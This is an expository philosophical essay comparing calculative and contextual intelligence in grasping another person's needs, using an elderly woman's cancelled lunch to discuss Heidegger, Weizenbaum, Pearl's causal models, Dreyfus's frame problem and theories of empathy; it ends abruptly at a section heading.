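# Calculative and contextual intelligence in understanding what others need

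## The two kinds of intelligence and what it would mean to separate them

Calculative intelligence and contextual intelligence are two ways of deciding what to do. Calculative intelligence means reaching an answer by explicit steps over stated facts, options and effects, as an accountant does with a budget. Contextual intelligence means grasping what matters in a particular situation without first listing what might be relevant. Most people use both, often within the same minute. Philosophers and critics of computing have long treated them as different in kind, and some hold that people rely on contextual intelligence to understand one another. Whether it can exist without calculative intelligence depends on what counts as calculating and on what there is to understand about another being's needs.

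Suppose Mrs Okafor, who is 80, tells her care assistant to cancel Sunday's restaurant lunch with her sister. She clearly wants the lunch cancelled. But the restaurant is loud on Sundays and her hearing has got worse, so she may need somewhere quiet enough to hear her sister. Or she may have quarrelled with her sister, or be tired and sure of her decision.

An assistant who works calculatively lists the options (keep the lunch, cancel it, or move it to another week), adds what he knows about the deposit and the sister's train ticket, and compares the effects. His answer depends on what he has listed, so if he leaves out noise, careful weighing will not reveal the omission. An assistant with contextual intelligence has noticed the television getting louder since the spring, so when he hears the request he asks whether the restaurant is the problem, without first considering the menu, the weather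 and her bank balance. He can still be wrong, because someone who has just noticed her hearing may start to explain everything she does by deafness.

### Older versions of the contrast

More than one author has drawn this distinction. One well-known version comes from the German philosopher Martin Heidegger's "Memorial Address", a 1955 speech in his home town honouring the composer Conradin Kreutzer. In Heidegger's account, calculative thinking means working out how to make given conditions serve some purpose. It includes planning, organising and scientific research, and need not involve numbers. Meditative thinking means dwelling on the meaning of what is closest to us, here and now, and it takes practice and patience. Heidegger thought both kinds were justified, but he feared that technology would dazzle people until they accepted calculation as the only way to think.

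The assistant comparing a deposit with a train ticket is calculating in Heidegger's sense, whether or not he writes down a figure. Noticing that an old woman cannot hear does not fit well with meditative thinking, because Heidegger's subject was how people should live with technology whose meaning they do not see. He recommended being ready to use devices and also to let them go. Applying the speech to care for a particular person extends it beyond that subject.

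In his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*, Joseph Weizenbaum, the computer scientist who wrote the early chatbot ELIZA, applied the contrast to the practical question of what computers should be allowed to do. According to a summary by the Social Science Research Council, he distinguished deciding, a computation that someone could eventually program, from choosing, which is the product of judgment and involves factors such as emotion. He accepted that artificial intelligence might be possible but held that people should never let computers make important decisions, because computers would always lack compassion and wisdom.

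A University of St Andrews lecture slide on the book retells one of his examples of what he called the "imperialism of instrumental reason". Some scientists wanted to stop the carpet bombing of Vietnam. They did not think moral grounds were enough, so they proposed the widespread use of landmines as an alternative. In working out how to replace the bombing, they had lost sight of why they wanted it to stop.

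Heidegger objects to one habit of mind crowding out another, while Weizenbaum is mainly concerned with which decisions people should hand over to computers. The philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith later drew a similar distinction between reckoning and judgment, which Melanie Mitchell describes in *On Brian Cantwell Smith and the Promise of AI*. None of these distinctions settles whether a person who grasps another's need does so without any representation of causes and effects. Answering that question requires a clear account of what such a representation is.

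### Causal models

A causal model represents what affects what, and can be used to work out what would happen if something were changed. A small one for Mrs Okafor has three variables: how loud the room is, how much of her sister's talk she can follow, and whether she asks to cancel.

loudness → following the talk → asking to cancel

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts questions about such a system into three levels: observing, intervening, and asking what would have happened. To see the difference, suppose the sisters book half of their lunches in loud rooms and half in quiet ones, and Mrs Okafor asks to cancel 80% of the loud lunches and 10% of the quiet ones.

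Observation comes first. The assistant hears that she asked to cancel a lunch, but not where it was. How likely is it that the room was loud?

P(loud | she asks to cancel) = (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1) ≈ 0.89

Her request is good evidence of noise. Now suppose that the assistant picks a lunch at random and cancels it himself, in her name and without asking her. Pearl writes this as do(cancel), to mark that somebody set the variable from outside. The chance that the room was loud is then just what it was before:

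P(loud | do(cancel)) = 0.5

The assistant can learn something about the room from seeing a cancellation but not from making one himself, because no arrow runs from the cancellation back to the noise. If he intervenes on the noise instead, by moving a lunch from a loud room to a quiet one, the model predicts that the chance of her cancelling falls from 80% to 10%. That prediction depends on the arrows being right. Suppose her sister tends to pick loud places when the two are on bad terms. Then the quarrels account for some of the cancellations, and a quieter room will help less than he would expect from the records.

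Questions at the third level are about something that has already happened. Last month Mrs Okafor did go to the restaurant, and she hardly spoke. Would she have joined in if the room had been quiet? Pearl's method is to use what happened to infer the particulars of that day, change the one variable in question, and work out what would have followed. If Mrs Okafor's hearing aid had a flat battery, a quiet room might have made little difference that Sunday, even though quiet rooms help her on most Sundays. So someone can know what a change usually does without knowing what it would have done in a particular case.

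A person can have a causal model without drawing it as a diagram. A model is implicit if an observer could recover its information from an agent's behaviour or internal states, even if the agent doesn't consult it step by step. An old friend who usually steers Mrs Okafor to the corner table may say that she never thinks about it. But if the friend picks a different table when the corner one is next to the kitchen door, and doesn't bother when the restaurant is empty, her choices carry information about noise and hearing. AI researchers also use the term "world model" for a model that predicts the next state of the environment from the present state and an action. Such a model can predict what will happen if the assistant cancels, yet be unable to determine what would have happened last month if things had gone differently.

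### Wants, needs and interests

A want is what a person prefers or asks for, whether or not it is good for them. A need is something a person must have to avoid harm or to live as they reasonably would. A person's interests are whatever makes their life go better, including met needs and the wants they would stand by.

Philosophers disagree about whether needs have any special importance. The political theorist Brian Barry argued that "she needs X" is always short for "she needs X in order to get Y", so that only Y matters. David Wiggins replied in "Claims of Need" that the word has two senses, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out in *Needs in Moral and Political Philosophy*. In the instrumental sense, the purpose can be almost anything. An arsonist needs a match, for example, but nobody has a reason to give him one. In the categorical sense, the purpose is part of the word's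 meaning: the person needs the thing to avoid harm. Mrs Okafor needs the restaurant's telephone number in the instrumental sense. If losing touch with her sister would harm her, she needs that contact in the categorical sense, and it would be odd to ask what she needs it for.

Wiggins also grades needs by how bad the harm would be, how urgent it is to prevent it, whether the need is entrenched (hard to alter), and whether something else would do instead. Mrs Okafor could get most of what this restaurant offers her from another one, but a sister is harder to replace.

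Harry Frankfurt, whose account the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes, distinguishes needs by the desires behind them. If Mrs Okafor needs a table at this restaurant only because she fancies its fish, her need rests on a desire she could drop. An addict's need rests on a desire he cannot get rid of, and a sick person's need for medicine does not rest on a desire at all. Frankfurt argues that going without harms the person only in the last two cases, and that the word "need" has its special moral force only there. Even then the force has limits. In *Necessity and Desire* (1984) he points out that it is often sensible to give up something one needs badly for something one merely wants. Mrs Okafor might know that she needs company and still prefer to spend this Sunday with a book, so we have to consider interests as well as needs.

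Wiggins's test is, roughly, that a person needs a thing if she has it in every realistic future in which she escapes harm. Russ Colton, in *To Have a Need* (2023), objects that this rules out too much. Someone stranded in the desert at sunset needs warm clothes, needs a campfire, and needs a vehicle to drive to safety. But none of these is present in every future in which the person survives, so on Wiggins's test the person needs only something general, such as "whatever will keep me warm or get me out". Similarly, Mrs Okafor would need "somewhere she can hear" but would not need her sister's kitchen, even if it were the only quiet place on offer.

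Colton instead proposes comparing a person's life from now on with and without the thing in question. She needs it if having it would make her life less unsatisfactory for a time and also better on the whole. Skipping a worthwhile dentist appointment makes tomorrow less unpleasant, but nobody needs to skip it, because the months afterwards go worse. Similarly, cancelling lunch would spare Mrs Okafor a miserable two hours, but it could also mean that she stops seeing her sister, in which case she wants to cancel but doesn't need to. When outcomes are uncertain, Colton compares expected values, so a person can need a seat belt even on a journey that would have ended safely without one.

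This brings needs close to Pearl's levels. Saying that Mrs Okafor needs a quiet room means that her life would go differently with one than without one, which observation alone cannot establish. Asking whether she will need one next Sunday means asking what effect a change would have, and asking whether she needed one at last month's lunch means asking what would have happened otherwise. This does not show that whoever meets her need must have a causal model, since a need can depend on causes that the helper knows nothing about. But what she needs depends on cause and effect, so the idea of understanding it with no causal model at all is harder to defend than it first appears.

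Needs differ from wants in another way. McLeod (2011), in *Knowledge of Need*, argues that nobody feels a need directly. People feel thirst or pain, which are signs of needs as symptoms are signs of disease. A man whose medicine makes him thirsty may want to drink without needing water. A patient may need dialysis and not know it until the doctor explains. Trees have needs but no mental life. People therefore learn of needs, including their own, from what others tell them and by inference from signs.

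If McLeod is right, theory of mind alone is not enough to understand what someone needs. Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others and use these to predict their actions. A need is not a belief, a desire or an intention. The assistant could know everything Mrs Okafor thinks and wants this week and still have to find out whether a quiet room would help her.

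So a correct prediction of a want can miss a need altogether. If the sisters had booked every lunch last year at the same loud restaurant and Mrs Okafor had cancelled them all, an assistant who predicted "she will cancel" would have been right every time. He couldn't tell from his record what would have happened at a quiet restaurant, because the sisters never booked one. If he then started cancelling in advance to save her the trouble, his predictions would still look perfect while the sisters lost touch. Inverse planning, which means inferring goals and beliefs by asking which of them would make the observed actions sensible, could help him work out that she didn't want to sit there in silence, but he would still have to think of finding a quiet room.

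If other people can know Mrs Okafor's needs better than she does, they can also use that as an excuse to overrule her. Critics have long accused needs-based policy of this kind of paternalism. One common reply, reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that people can help settle what their own needs are. In Mrs Okafor's case, that means asking her. Asking is also part of caring, which here means being moved to act by another person's need and remaining ready to correct one's view of it.

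### Three questions

When the aim is to understand what someone needs, the question of whether contextual intelligence can do without calculation combines three questions: whether explicit calculation is necessary, whether a causal model in any form is necessary, and whether a causal model is sufficient.

Anyone who answers yes to the first question must also answer yes to the second, because nobody can reason explicitly about effects without some representation of what leads to what. Answering no to the first leaves the second open. McLeod describes a woman who knows her illness well. When she gets short of breath, she knows at once that she needs oxygen, without making an inference on the spot. But she can do this only because she or a doctor worked out the connection earlier. The friend with the corner table may likewise have had a good deal of causal information without calculating anything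 on the day. Someone who answers no to both questions needs a different sort of case, perhaps a waiter who seats every older customer in the quiet corner because that is the restaurant's custom. Mrs Okafor gets what she needs, but the two sides would disagree about whether the waiter has understood anything.

On the third question, imagine a nephew who sees that noise is the problem, knows that his aunt would go to lunch if it were at her sister's flat, and arranges it there so that she will be in a good mood when he asks for money. His causal model is excellent. Some people would say that he understands her need and exploits it. Others would say that he understands only how she works, because her need does not move him. Both can agree that a model is necessary. More simply, a model can correctly predict that she will spend Sunday at home, calm and alone, without settling whether that is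 a harm or a pleasant day off.

Much of the disagreement comes from treating these questions as one. A critic of AI points out that the friend did not calculate and concludes that she had no model. An engineer shows that she did have one and concludes that a better model is all a machine lacks. Each premise may well be true, but each conclusion answers a different question. If the friend suggested the sister's flat within half a second, her speed is some evidence that she did not work through a long chain of explicit steps, but it is no evidence about whether she had a model or why she wanted to help.

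## Arguments that responding to a situation is not calculation

Mrs Okafor's friend picks the right table without working anything out. Some philosophers argue that nobody could do this by calculation alone, however fast, because a calculation starts from a list of relevant facts and something else has to supply the list. Most of these arguments are about how people and animals deal with situations in general, and some extend to understanding another person's needs better than others.

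### Dreyfus and the frame problem

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus taught at MIT in the 1960s, when researchers there were trying to build intelligence out of symbols and rules. Marvin Minsky, the head of the AI laboratory, expected that a few million facts about everyday objects would give a program common sense. In *Why Heideggerian AI Failed*, Dreyfus (2007) recalls thinking that storing facts was the wrong problem, because a program with millions of them would still have to find the few that matter in the case at hand.

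One version of this difficulty is the frame problem. According to *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems* (2025), the computer scientists McCarthy and Hayes first raised it when they asked how a program could deal efficiently with facts that an action leaves unchanged. If Mrs Okafor's assistant moves lunch to another restaurant, the noise and the menu change, but her age and the price of stamps do not. The assistant doesn't think about stamps at all, whereas a program that reasons from stated facts needs some way to determine that it can ignore them.

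The philosopher Daniel Dennett illustrated the problem with a story about a robot that has to fetch its spare battery from a room with a time bomb in it. The battery and the bomb are on the same wagon, so when the robot pulls the wagon out, the bomb comes too. Its designers then build a robot that works out the consequences of its actions. This robot has just proved that moving the wagon won't change the colour of the walls, and has started a proof about how many times the wheels will turn, when the bomb explodes. A third robot can tell relevant consequences from irrelevant ones, but it is still listing the irrelevant ones when the bomb explodes.

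Minsky's own solution was to store facts in "frames". A frame describes a typical situation, such as a birthday party, and lists what normally matters there. Dreyfus replied that a program would need another frame to recognise which situation it was in. His argument goes like this:

1. To act well in a situation, an agent has to pick out what is relevant in it.
2. An agent that does this by applying a rule or frame must first recognise that the rule fits the situation.
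3. If recognising this takes a further rule, the same difficulty comes up again, without end.
4. People do pick out what is relevant, and they don't get stuck.

So people do not ultimately find what is relevant by applying rules. In Mrs Okafor's case, a frame for lunch with an elderly relative might include noise as a relevant factor, but the assistant would still have to decide whether to use that frame or the one for a family quarrel.

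Dreyfus thinks people instead cope skilfully, an idea he takes from Heidegger and the French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty. A teacher who knows her classroom ignores the chalk dust in the corners and opens a window when it gets warm. She takes for granted that writing "open windows" on the board won't open them. Experience has changed how the room looks to her, so she doesn't have to search a list of facts about it. This seems harder to explain when the relevant fact is unexpected. Someone betting on a horse normally considers its age, its jockey and its past races, but an experienced gambler will also see why it matters that the horse is allergic to goldenrod, or that the jockey has just had a fight with the owner. Dreyfus admits that this ability can seem magical, since anything might be relevant to anything else.

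He takes a possible explanation from the neuroscientist Walter Freeman, who studied how rabbits learn smells. A hungry rabbit sniffs until it finds food, and its success strengthens connections in the part of the brain that handles smell. The next time it meets a similar smell, activity across that whole region settles into a characteristic pattern, much as a ball rolls to the bottom of a bowl. Each smell that has mattered to the rabbit has its own pattern, and learning a new one slightly shifts all the others. Freeman argues that the pattern reflects what the smell means for the rabbit, so the rabbit does not have to identify a carrot first and then infer that it should eat it.

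### What the regress leaves open

Alan Turing had answered a simpler version of the argument in 1950, in "Computing Machinery and Intelligence". It held that people cannot be machines because no set of rules could tell a person what to do in every circumstance, such as when a traffic light shows red and green together. Turing distinguished rules of conduct from laws of behaviour. A person can be aware of a rule of conduct, such as "stop at red lights", and act on it. A law of behaviour describes what a body does, as in "if you pinch him he will squeak". People may lack a complete set of rules of conduct and still follow complete laws of behaviour, and failing to find such laws doesn't show that there are none. As an example, Turing described a small program he had written that answered one sixteen-figure number with another, and he defied anyone to learn enough from its answers to predict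 the next.

Given his distinction, the regress is a problem for rules that an agent has to look up and match to the situation, but not for a mechanism that simply responds. Freeman's rabbit is such a mechanism, and Dreyfus accepts that a digital computer can model how the rabbit's brain moves from one pattern to the next.

Engineers now produce mechanisms of this sort by training. Dreyfus and Dreyfus, in *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain*, had already contrasted two visions of what computers could be, and it was the second, modelling the brain, that led to today's neural networks. Current language models use a type of network called a transformer. For each word in a passage, the network computes a score *s* for how much every other word should influence it, and then converts the scores into weights that add up to 1:

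weight of word *i* = exp(*s*ᵢ) / sum of exp(*s*ⱼ) over all the words *j*

Suppose that in a message about Mrs Okafor the word "cancel" scores 3 with "hearing", 1 with "Sunday" and 0 with "menu". The weights are then about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. In a message about a food allergy, "menu" might get the highest weight. Nobody wrote a rule about hearing, and the network doesn't need a further rule for when to apply its weights.

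*The Metaphysics We Train* (2026) continues Dreyfus's criticism but concedes that transformers appear to have solved the mechanical problem he identified. It objects that computing relevance is different from caring about it. That may be true, but it is no longer an argument that a machine cannot find what is relevant. *Machines of Meaning* (2024) argues that a version of the frame problem remains, because a language model is limited to its original training data and cannot keep learning as language changes. A model can still use new information in the message it is answering. The limitation would matter more over months of looking after someone whose hearing was getting worse, unless the changes were recorded outside the model.

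Skilled coping may involve an implicit model, although Dreyfus says that it doesn't involve representations at all. An implicit model, as defined earlier, only has to be recoverable from behaviour or internal states, and Freeman could recover what a smell meant to a rabbit from its brain activity. So the rabbit carries information about its surroundings without consulting it, but this may not amount to a causal model.

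The best evidence that an agent can do without a causal model is in one of Dreyfus's footnotes. He suggests adding a kind of learning to Freeman's account, in which the animal learns how much reward to expect as it acts. If a carrot turns out to be stuck, the expected reward drops and the rabbit tries something else, such as dragging it, without needing a picture of the goal. An agent that learned only in this way could act well in familiar surroundings. But when the restaurant moves the kitchen door beside the corner table, Mrs Okafor's friend changes tables straight away. An assistant who had learned only that lunches there go well would keep choosing that table, at least until a few lunches had gone badly.

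Coping also differs from understanding someone else. Dreyfus writes about what matters to the one who copes, and deliberately concentrates on the kind of significance that people share with animals. The rabbit notices carrots because it is hungry. The assistant's hearing is fine, so noise doesn't bother him and his own needs won't make him notice it. He has to have learned what affects Mrs Okafor, and the argument about coping doesn't explain how he learns this.

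### Whether relevance can be formalised

Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024), in *Naturalizing relevance realization*, extend the regress to every living thing, including bacteria. One of the co-authors is the cognitive scientist John Vervaeke, who had earlier developed the theory of "relevance realization", meaning the process by which an organism settles what matters in its surroundings. The paper contrasts small worlds, such as a game of chess, where all the options and goals are fixed, with the large world that organisms live in. Its central argument has four premises:

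1. An algorithm can only work on a problem that already has a definite goal and a definite range of things to consider.
2. In a large world nobody can list in advance everything that might be relevant, and the relevant things have no property in common from which to derive a list.
3. Treating the choice of what to consider as one more optimisation problem means defining that problem too, and so on without end.
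4. Organisms do manage to settle what is relevant.

Jaeger and colleagues conclude that no algorithm can completely capture how organisms respond to a situation. Rules of thumb don't help, because an organism has to recognise the kind of problem it faces before it can choose a rule. They compare their conclusion to Gödel's incompleteness theorems, which show that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some truths unproved. They also draw on the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen, who argued that algorithmic models can never fully describe a system whose parts produce one another, as the parts of a cell do.

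The comparison with Gödel is only an analogy. His theorems are about formal systems and don't show that organisms can do something such systems cannot. The second premise also supports less than it seems to. Nobody can list every English sentence in advance, but a finite grammar can produce any of them as needed. In the same way, a program might come up with new things to consider without having a complete list. Jaeger and colleagues would answer that a grammar still works within a fixed vocabulary, while organisms can change theirs. The regress does not settle whether a finite brain really has no such limits.

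The word "completely" also limits the claim, since Jaeger and colleagues accept that algorithms can imitate parts of the process. A program that helps Mrs Okafor would have to detect noise, stairs and tiredness, but it wouldn't have to reproduce everything a living thing can do or evolve into. So the argument could be sound without setting any limit on how useful the program might be to her.

Vervaeke's theory was originally compatible with computation. A 2012 version described relevance in economic terms, as dividing limited resources between competing strategies, such as exploring new options and exploiting familiar ones. Jaeger and colleagues acknowledge that this version stays within a computational framework, and they set out to ground it in biology. *Realize What Matters* (2026) instead translates the 2012 theory into computational principles for organising large amounts of information.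 It treats choosing how to represent a problem as part of solving it, and the choice depends on the task and changes as the reasoner learns more. The translation may not capture the whole theory, but it shows that people can accept the theory of relevance and still reject the conclusion about algorithms.

Jaeger and colleagues argue that organisms need models, because an organism can only tell what is relevant if it can somehow anticipate the results of its actions. Even a bacterium has a predictive internal model in their sense, because it swims towards sugar as if it expected food there, and sometimes it is wrong. The model need not be explicit, and may just be a habit that helped the bacterium's ancestors survive. This is a generous use of the word "model", since the habit carries the information that swimming up a sugar gradient usually leads to food, but very little about what would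 happen if conditions changed.

They write about what matters to the organism itself, whose most basic goal is to stay alive, so applying their argument to other people's needs again extends it. They do suggest, in a passage they call speculative, that an animal dealing with a complex social world must at some point have accurate models of other living things. If that is right, the assistant needs an implicit model of Mrs Okafor, even if nobody could write down everything he knows about her.

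### Judgment and the limits of any model

Brian Cantwell Smith accepts that a machine can have a model but argues that having one is not enough. He uses "reckoning" to mean the manipulation of representations that a system receives as input, whether by rule-based programs or neural networks. *On Brian Cantwell Smith and the Promise of AI* quotes his 2019 book, which defines judgment as "a form of dispassionate deliberative thought". For Smith, judgment also requires ethical commitment and responsible action that suits the situation.

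*What's Still Lacking in Artificial Intelligence*, published in Scientific American, argues that a model of the world is not enough for dealing properly with a situation. Any model depends on some way of dividing the world into objects and properties, so no finite model, causal or otherwise, can include everything that may turn out to matter. Dealing properly with a situation includes noticing when that way of dividing the world has failed, which requires something beyond the model to judge whether the model is adequate.

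Smith imagines seeing his coffee cup leap two inches into the air. He would not believe it. He knows that cups don't do that, so he would suspect that he had blinked or that someone had knocked the desk. He also notes that people entrust childcare to adults. A child left in charge might protest after a disaster, "But I did everything you said!" No set of instructions could have covered everything that mattered. Similarly, Mrs Okafor's assistant could follow every instruction in her care plan and still let her down.

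Both examples involve a model. Smith needs causal knowledge to suspect the desk, and he uses it to correct what he seems to see. He also calls judgment deliberative, so it isn't the opposite of explicit thought.

The obvious reply is that revising a model is itself a computation, one level up. Suppose the assistant has two explanations for Mrs Okafor's cancellations. On the noise explanation, she cancels 80% of lunches in loud rooms and 10% in quiet ones. On the quarrel explanation, she cancels 80% when she and her sister are on bad terms and 10% when they are on good terms. If he thinks the two equally likely and she then cancels a loud lunch while the sisters are getting on well, he can compare them:

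P(noise explanation | she cancels) = 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.1) ≈ 0.89

Suppose Mrs Okafor's sister, who is still on good terms with her, now starts holding the lunches at her own quiet flat, and Mrs Okafor cancels three in a row. If the cancellations are independent, the probability of all three is 0.1³, or 1 in 1,000, under either explanation. They therefore don't favour one explanation over the other, but such a low probability under both suggests that each is missing something. When the assistant asks why she cancelled, he learns that the flat is on the third floor and the lift is broken.

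A program could make the same comparison and start looking for a new variable when the figures got too low. Smith could answer that it would find the stairs only if it already had some concept of stairs, but the same is true of the assistant, since nobody has a complete view of the world against which to check their own. The argument does show that a good model can be wrong in a way that none of its own variables would reveal, so whoever relies on it has to be ready to change it.

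Smith also thinks a system with judgment must have something at stake and care whether it is right. The calculation about the lunches does not address this requirement, because a program could revise its model of Mrs Okafor perfectly and still be as unmoved by her needs as the nephew who wanted money.

### The man who goes on making an omelette

Hasselberger and Lott (2023), in *Where lies the grail?*, ask what people mean by human-level intelligence and distinguish efficient task-completion from intelligent engagement in activity. Someone completes a task efficiently if they reach the result that defines success, such as checkmate. To engage intelligently in an activity, they must also judge when, where, how and why to do it. A man who keeps making an excellent omelette while the fire alarm sounds and his house burns down is good at the task but is acting extremely foolishly.

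Hasselberger and Lott start from the premises that acting intelligently includes grasping what matters most in the circumstances, and that someone can carry out a task well and predict the results correctly without grasping this. They conclude that ordinary practical intelligence is more than skill at tasks plus knowledge of how the world works. The man at the stove may know exactly how quickly fire spreads. They argue that his mistake is mainly a failure to recognise what matters.

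A defender of calculation could say that the man has left something out of his sums. If he valued the house at £300,000 and the omelette at £3, he would calculate that he should leave. The example therefore shows that nobody can decide what to do from predictions alone, because a prediction that the house will burn down does not include a judgment that this would be bad. It does not show that nobody can calculate what matters. The example also assumes causal knowledge, since the man would see no reason to leave if he had no idea what fire does.

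Hasselberger and Lott have a better answer when the aim itself is unclear. Locking a door has an obvious test of success, but part of hosting a good party or being a good father is working out what would count as success. The assistant can't look up how much a good Sunday is worth to Mrs Okafor if she is still deciding whether she wants company. She might make up her mind by listing her reasons, but people more often do this without a list. Hasselberger and Lott describe someone who sees, without reasoning it through, that now is a good time for a walk with her grandmother, in this park and for about this long.

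Most of Hasselberger and Lott's discussion is about how people run their own lives, including their relationships and long-term projects. They come closer to another person's needs with an example in which a cook should stop making an omelette to attend to a dear friend who walks in crying inconsolably. The example shows whom the cook should attend to, but not what the friend needs, which might be advice or just someone to sit with. They also ask whether a care-giving robot could have a kind of wisdom limited to domestic care, and leave the question open.

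### The authors' forecasts about AI

Dreyfus's argument about how people deal with situations can be sound even if he was wrong about what engineers would build. He was right to distrust the early enthusiasts. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion by 1967, but Deep Blue did not beat Garry Kasparov in a match until 1997.

The forecast at the end of the 2007 paper has held up less well. Dreyfus thought that a machine could only learn to act intelligently in our world if its program included a detailed model of a body and motivations like ours, and that computers with such models "haven't a chance of being realized in the real world". Nobody has built one, but language models without any such body now write code and hold fluent conversations, so his condition was too strict if that kind of work counts as acting intelligently. He also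 quoted the philosopher Jerry Fodor's 1983 remark that nobody had any idea how to make a whole system of beliefs bear on a single judgment by computation. Trained networks now do something close to this when they choose the next word using a whole document and what they have learned from many others.

In the Scientific American article, Smith predicts that faster processors, more data and better algorithms will not bring deep learning to general intelligence. In *On Brian Cantwell Smith and the Promise of AI*, Melanie Mitchell counts gold medals in mathematics competitions and predictions of protein structure among the achievements of reckoning, but still thinks nobody has begun to work out how to build judgment. Later systems have done more by reckoning than many people expected. They have not refuted Smith's forecast, but it is hard to see how any test result could, since judgment in his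 sense requires caring.

Jaeger and colleagues call it a "pipe dream" to hope for purely algorithmic systems that think and act like human beings. They also claim that an algorithm can solve only problems that its rules already encode, explicitly or implicitly. But language models now solve many problems that nobody specifically programmed them to solve. The claim holds only if everything a network learns in training counts as implicit encoding, and in that case it rules out very little. Hasselberger and Lott avoid this difficulty by taking no position on whether human-level AI is possible.

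### How the arguments bear on the three questions

The arguments are most convincing as reasons to think that explicit calculation isn't necessary. The regress in Dreyfus and in Jaeger and colleagues is a good reason, because anyone who reasons from stated facts must already have some other way of deciding which facts to state. Hasselberger and Lott support this with everyday examples in which people see what to do without deliberating. Smith adds little here, since the judgment he describes can involve a lot of explicit thought.

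Only Dreyfus argues that people can do without a model in any form. He makes a good case that skilled people don't consult one, but they could still have an implicit model, as Jaeger and colleagues think every organism does. His position is strongest where an agent can rely on what has worked before, and weakest in cases such as the moved kitchen door, where the friend responds correctly to a change that is new to her.

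Smith argues that a causal model is not sufficient because it may leave out the thing that matters, as the assistant's did when he knew about noise and quarrels but hadn't thought of the stairs. Hasselberger and Lott agree that it is not sufficient, but their reason is that someone can have all the relevant facts and give them the wrong importance. The assistant could fail Mrs Okafor in that way too, if he knew that she was losing touch with her sister and went on worrying about the deposit.

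## Arguments about what it takes to understand another person

Mrs Okafor's assistant has good hearing, so he can't tell from his own experience that she can't follow what her sister is saying in the restaurant. Philosophers and psychologists disagree about how he could find out. He might apply a theory of how minds work, imagine himself in her place, see the strain on her face, or come to understand her by dealing with her. These accounts differ mainly in how much he has to know about causes and effects. A separate dispute is about whether he could know exactly what she needs and still not care.

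### Understanding people through a theory

According to the "theory theory", people understand one another through an everyday theory of the mind, which they build in childhood and revise as they get new evidence, much as scientists do. In *Reconstructing constructivism*, Gopnik and Wellman (2012) describe intuitive theories as representing what causes what, often including things that nobody can observe. Such a theory lets people answer questions at all three of Pearl's levels, including what would have happened if things had gone differently.

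Gopnik and Wellman call the very general theories framework theories. One example is that people act on what they believe and want. Within that framework, the assistant can have a specific theory about Mrs Okafor, for example that she cancels when she expects not to hear. Children's frameworks change as they grow. They first understand emotions and actions, then intentions and simple facts about what people can see, and then the difference between knowing something and not knowing it. Later they understand that people act on their own picture of the world, which may be wrong.

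Gopnik and Wellman think that people learn these theories roughly according to Bayes' rule. Under this rule, the probability of an explanation given the evidence is proportional to how likely the explanation was beforehand, multiplied by how likely the evidence would be if the explanation were true. Suppose Mrs Okafor asks to cancel and gives no reason. From experience, the assistant thinks that she cancels because of tiredness 60% of the time, her hearing 30% and a quarrel 10%. When tiredness is the cause, she keeps quiet about it only 10% of the time, compared with 20% for her hearing and 60% for a quarrel.

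tiredness: 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06
hearing: 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06
quarrel: 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06

Her silence has made all three explanations equally likely, so he tries offering her a taxi both ways. If she is tired, there is an 80% chance that she will agree to go after all, but if the trouble is her hearing or a quarrel, the chance is only 10%. She turns the taxi down. The probability of tiredness falls from a third to 10%, and the other two explanations rise to 45% each. He still doesn't know which explanation is right, but he has learned more from making the offer than he did from her silence. Gopnik and Wellman review studies in which children between 16 months and 4 years old learn about causes in this way, by trying things out in play and by watching what other people's actions bring about.

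If toddlers respond to evidence as someone weighing explanations would, that shows at most that they have an implicit model. So the theory theory requires a causal model for understanding others, but not explicit calculation. Cuzzolin (2026), in *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind*, objects that it would be wasteful to create and store a very large number of theories about other people. Framework theories partly answer this objection, because the assistant can use one general theory for everybody and add a few details for Mrs Okafor.

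If McLeod is right about needs, a theory of the other person's mind would still give the assistant only part of what he has to know. Gopnik and Wellman note that children also build everyday theories of biology, and he needs a similar theory to connect her age with her trouble in noisy rooms.

### Imagining oneself in her place

The German philosopher Wilhelm Dilthey, who died in 1911, thought that scientific theory was the wrong model for understanding people. In his view, natural science explains events from the outside by showing that they follow general laws. Understanding a person, which he called *Verstehen*, means grasping from the inside how their experiences, purposes and expressions are connected. Its higher forms involve reliving the other person's experience in imagination.

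Simulation theory is a modern relative of this idea. Cuzzolin sums it up as asking how I would behave in someone else's shoes, with their beliefs and desires. The philosopher Alvin Goldman sets out the steps in *Simulating Minds* (2006). The assistant sets aside his own beliefs and desires, which Goldman calls quarantine, and pretends to have Mrs Okafor's. He then decides as he normally would, but from these pretended beliefs and desires, and treats the result as a prediction of her decision instead of acting on it. If quarantine often fails, that would explain why people so easily assume that others know and want what they themselves do. An assistant who loves lively restaurants could assume, without noticing, that Mrs Okafor does too.

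Karsten Stueber, in *Rediscovering Empathy* (2006), separates basic empathy, such as recognising that someone is angry, from re-enactive empathy, which means thinking through another person's reasons. His argument for the second kind resembles the frame problem. Whether a thought counts as a reason for someone depends on their situation and on what else they think, and no theory can list in advance everything that might matter. So if the assistant wants to know why Mrs Okafor cares so much about the price of her sister's train ticket, he has to imagine being in her situation and notice what strikes him as relevant, which is an ability he already uses in his own life.

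This account still includes a causal model, which is the assistant's own mind. An engineer can put a small model aircraft in a wind tunnel and learn how the real one will fly without solving any equations, because air flows around both in much the same way. When the assistant simulates a decision, his mind works like the small aircraft. He can change one input, such as where the sisters meet, and see how the decision changes. His mind therefore carries information about what would happen if things were different, which makes it an implicit model even if he has no theory of how people decide. Goldman could accept this, since he disputes the claim that people use a theory.

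How well this works depends on how alike the two people are. *Why AI Needs a “Genie Coefficient”* (2026) points out that requests are more likely to go wrong when two people differ in age, culture and background. The assistant might imagine Mrs Okafor's hearing loss as his own hearing with the volume turned down. But people who lose their hearing with age often find it hard to pick out speech from background noise, even when the speech is loud enough. He has to learn this from her or from someone else who knows about it.

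Another limit of simulation is that it reproduces people's mistakes about their own needs, and a more accurate simulation reproduces them more closely. If Mrs Okafor wrongly blames her bad Sundays on her sister's moods, an assistant who re-enacts her thinking perfectly will know what she wants and why, but will make the same mistake about what she needs.

### Seeing it in her face

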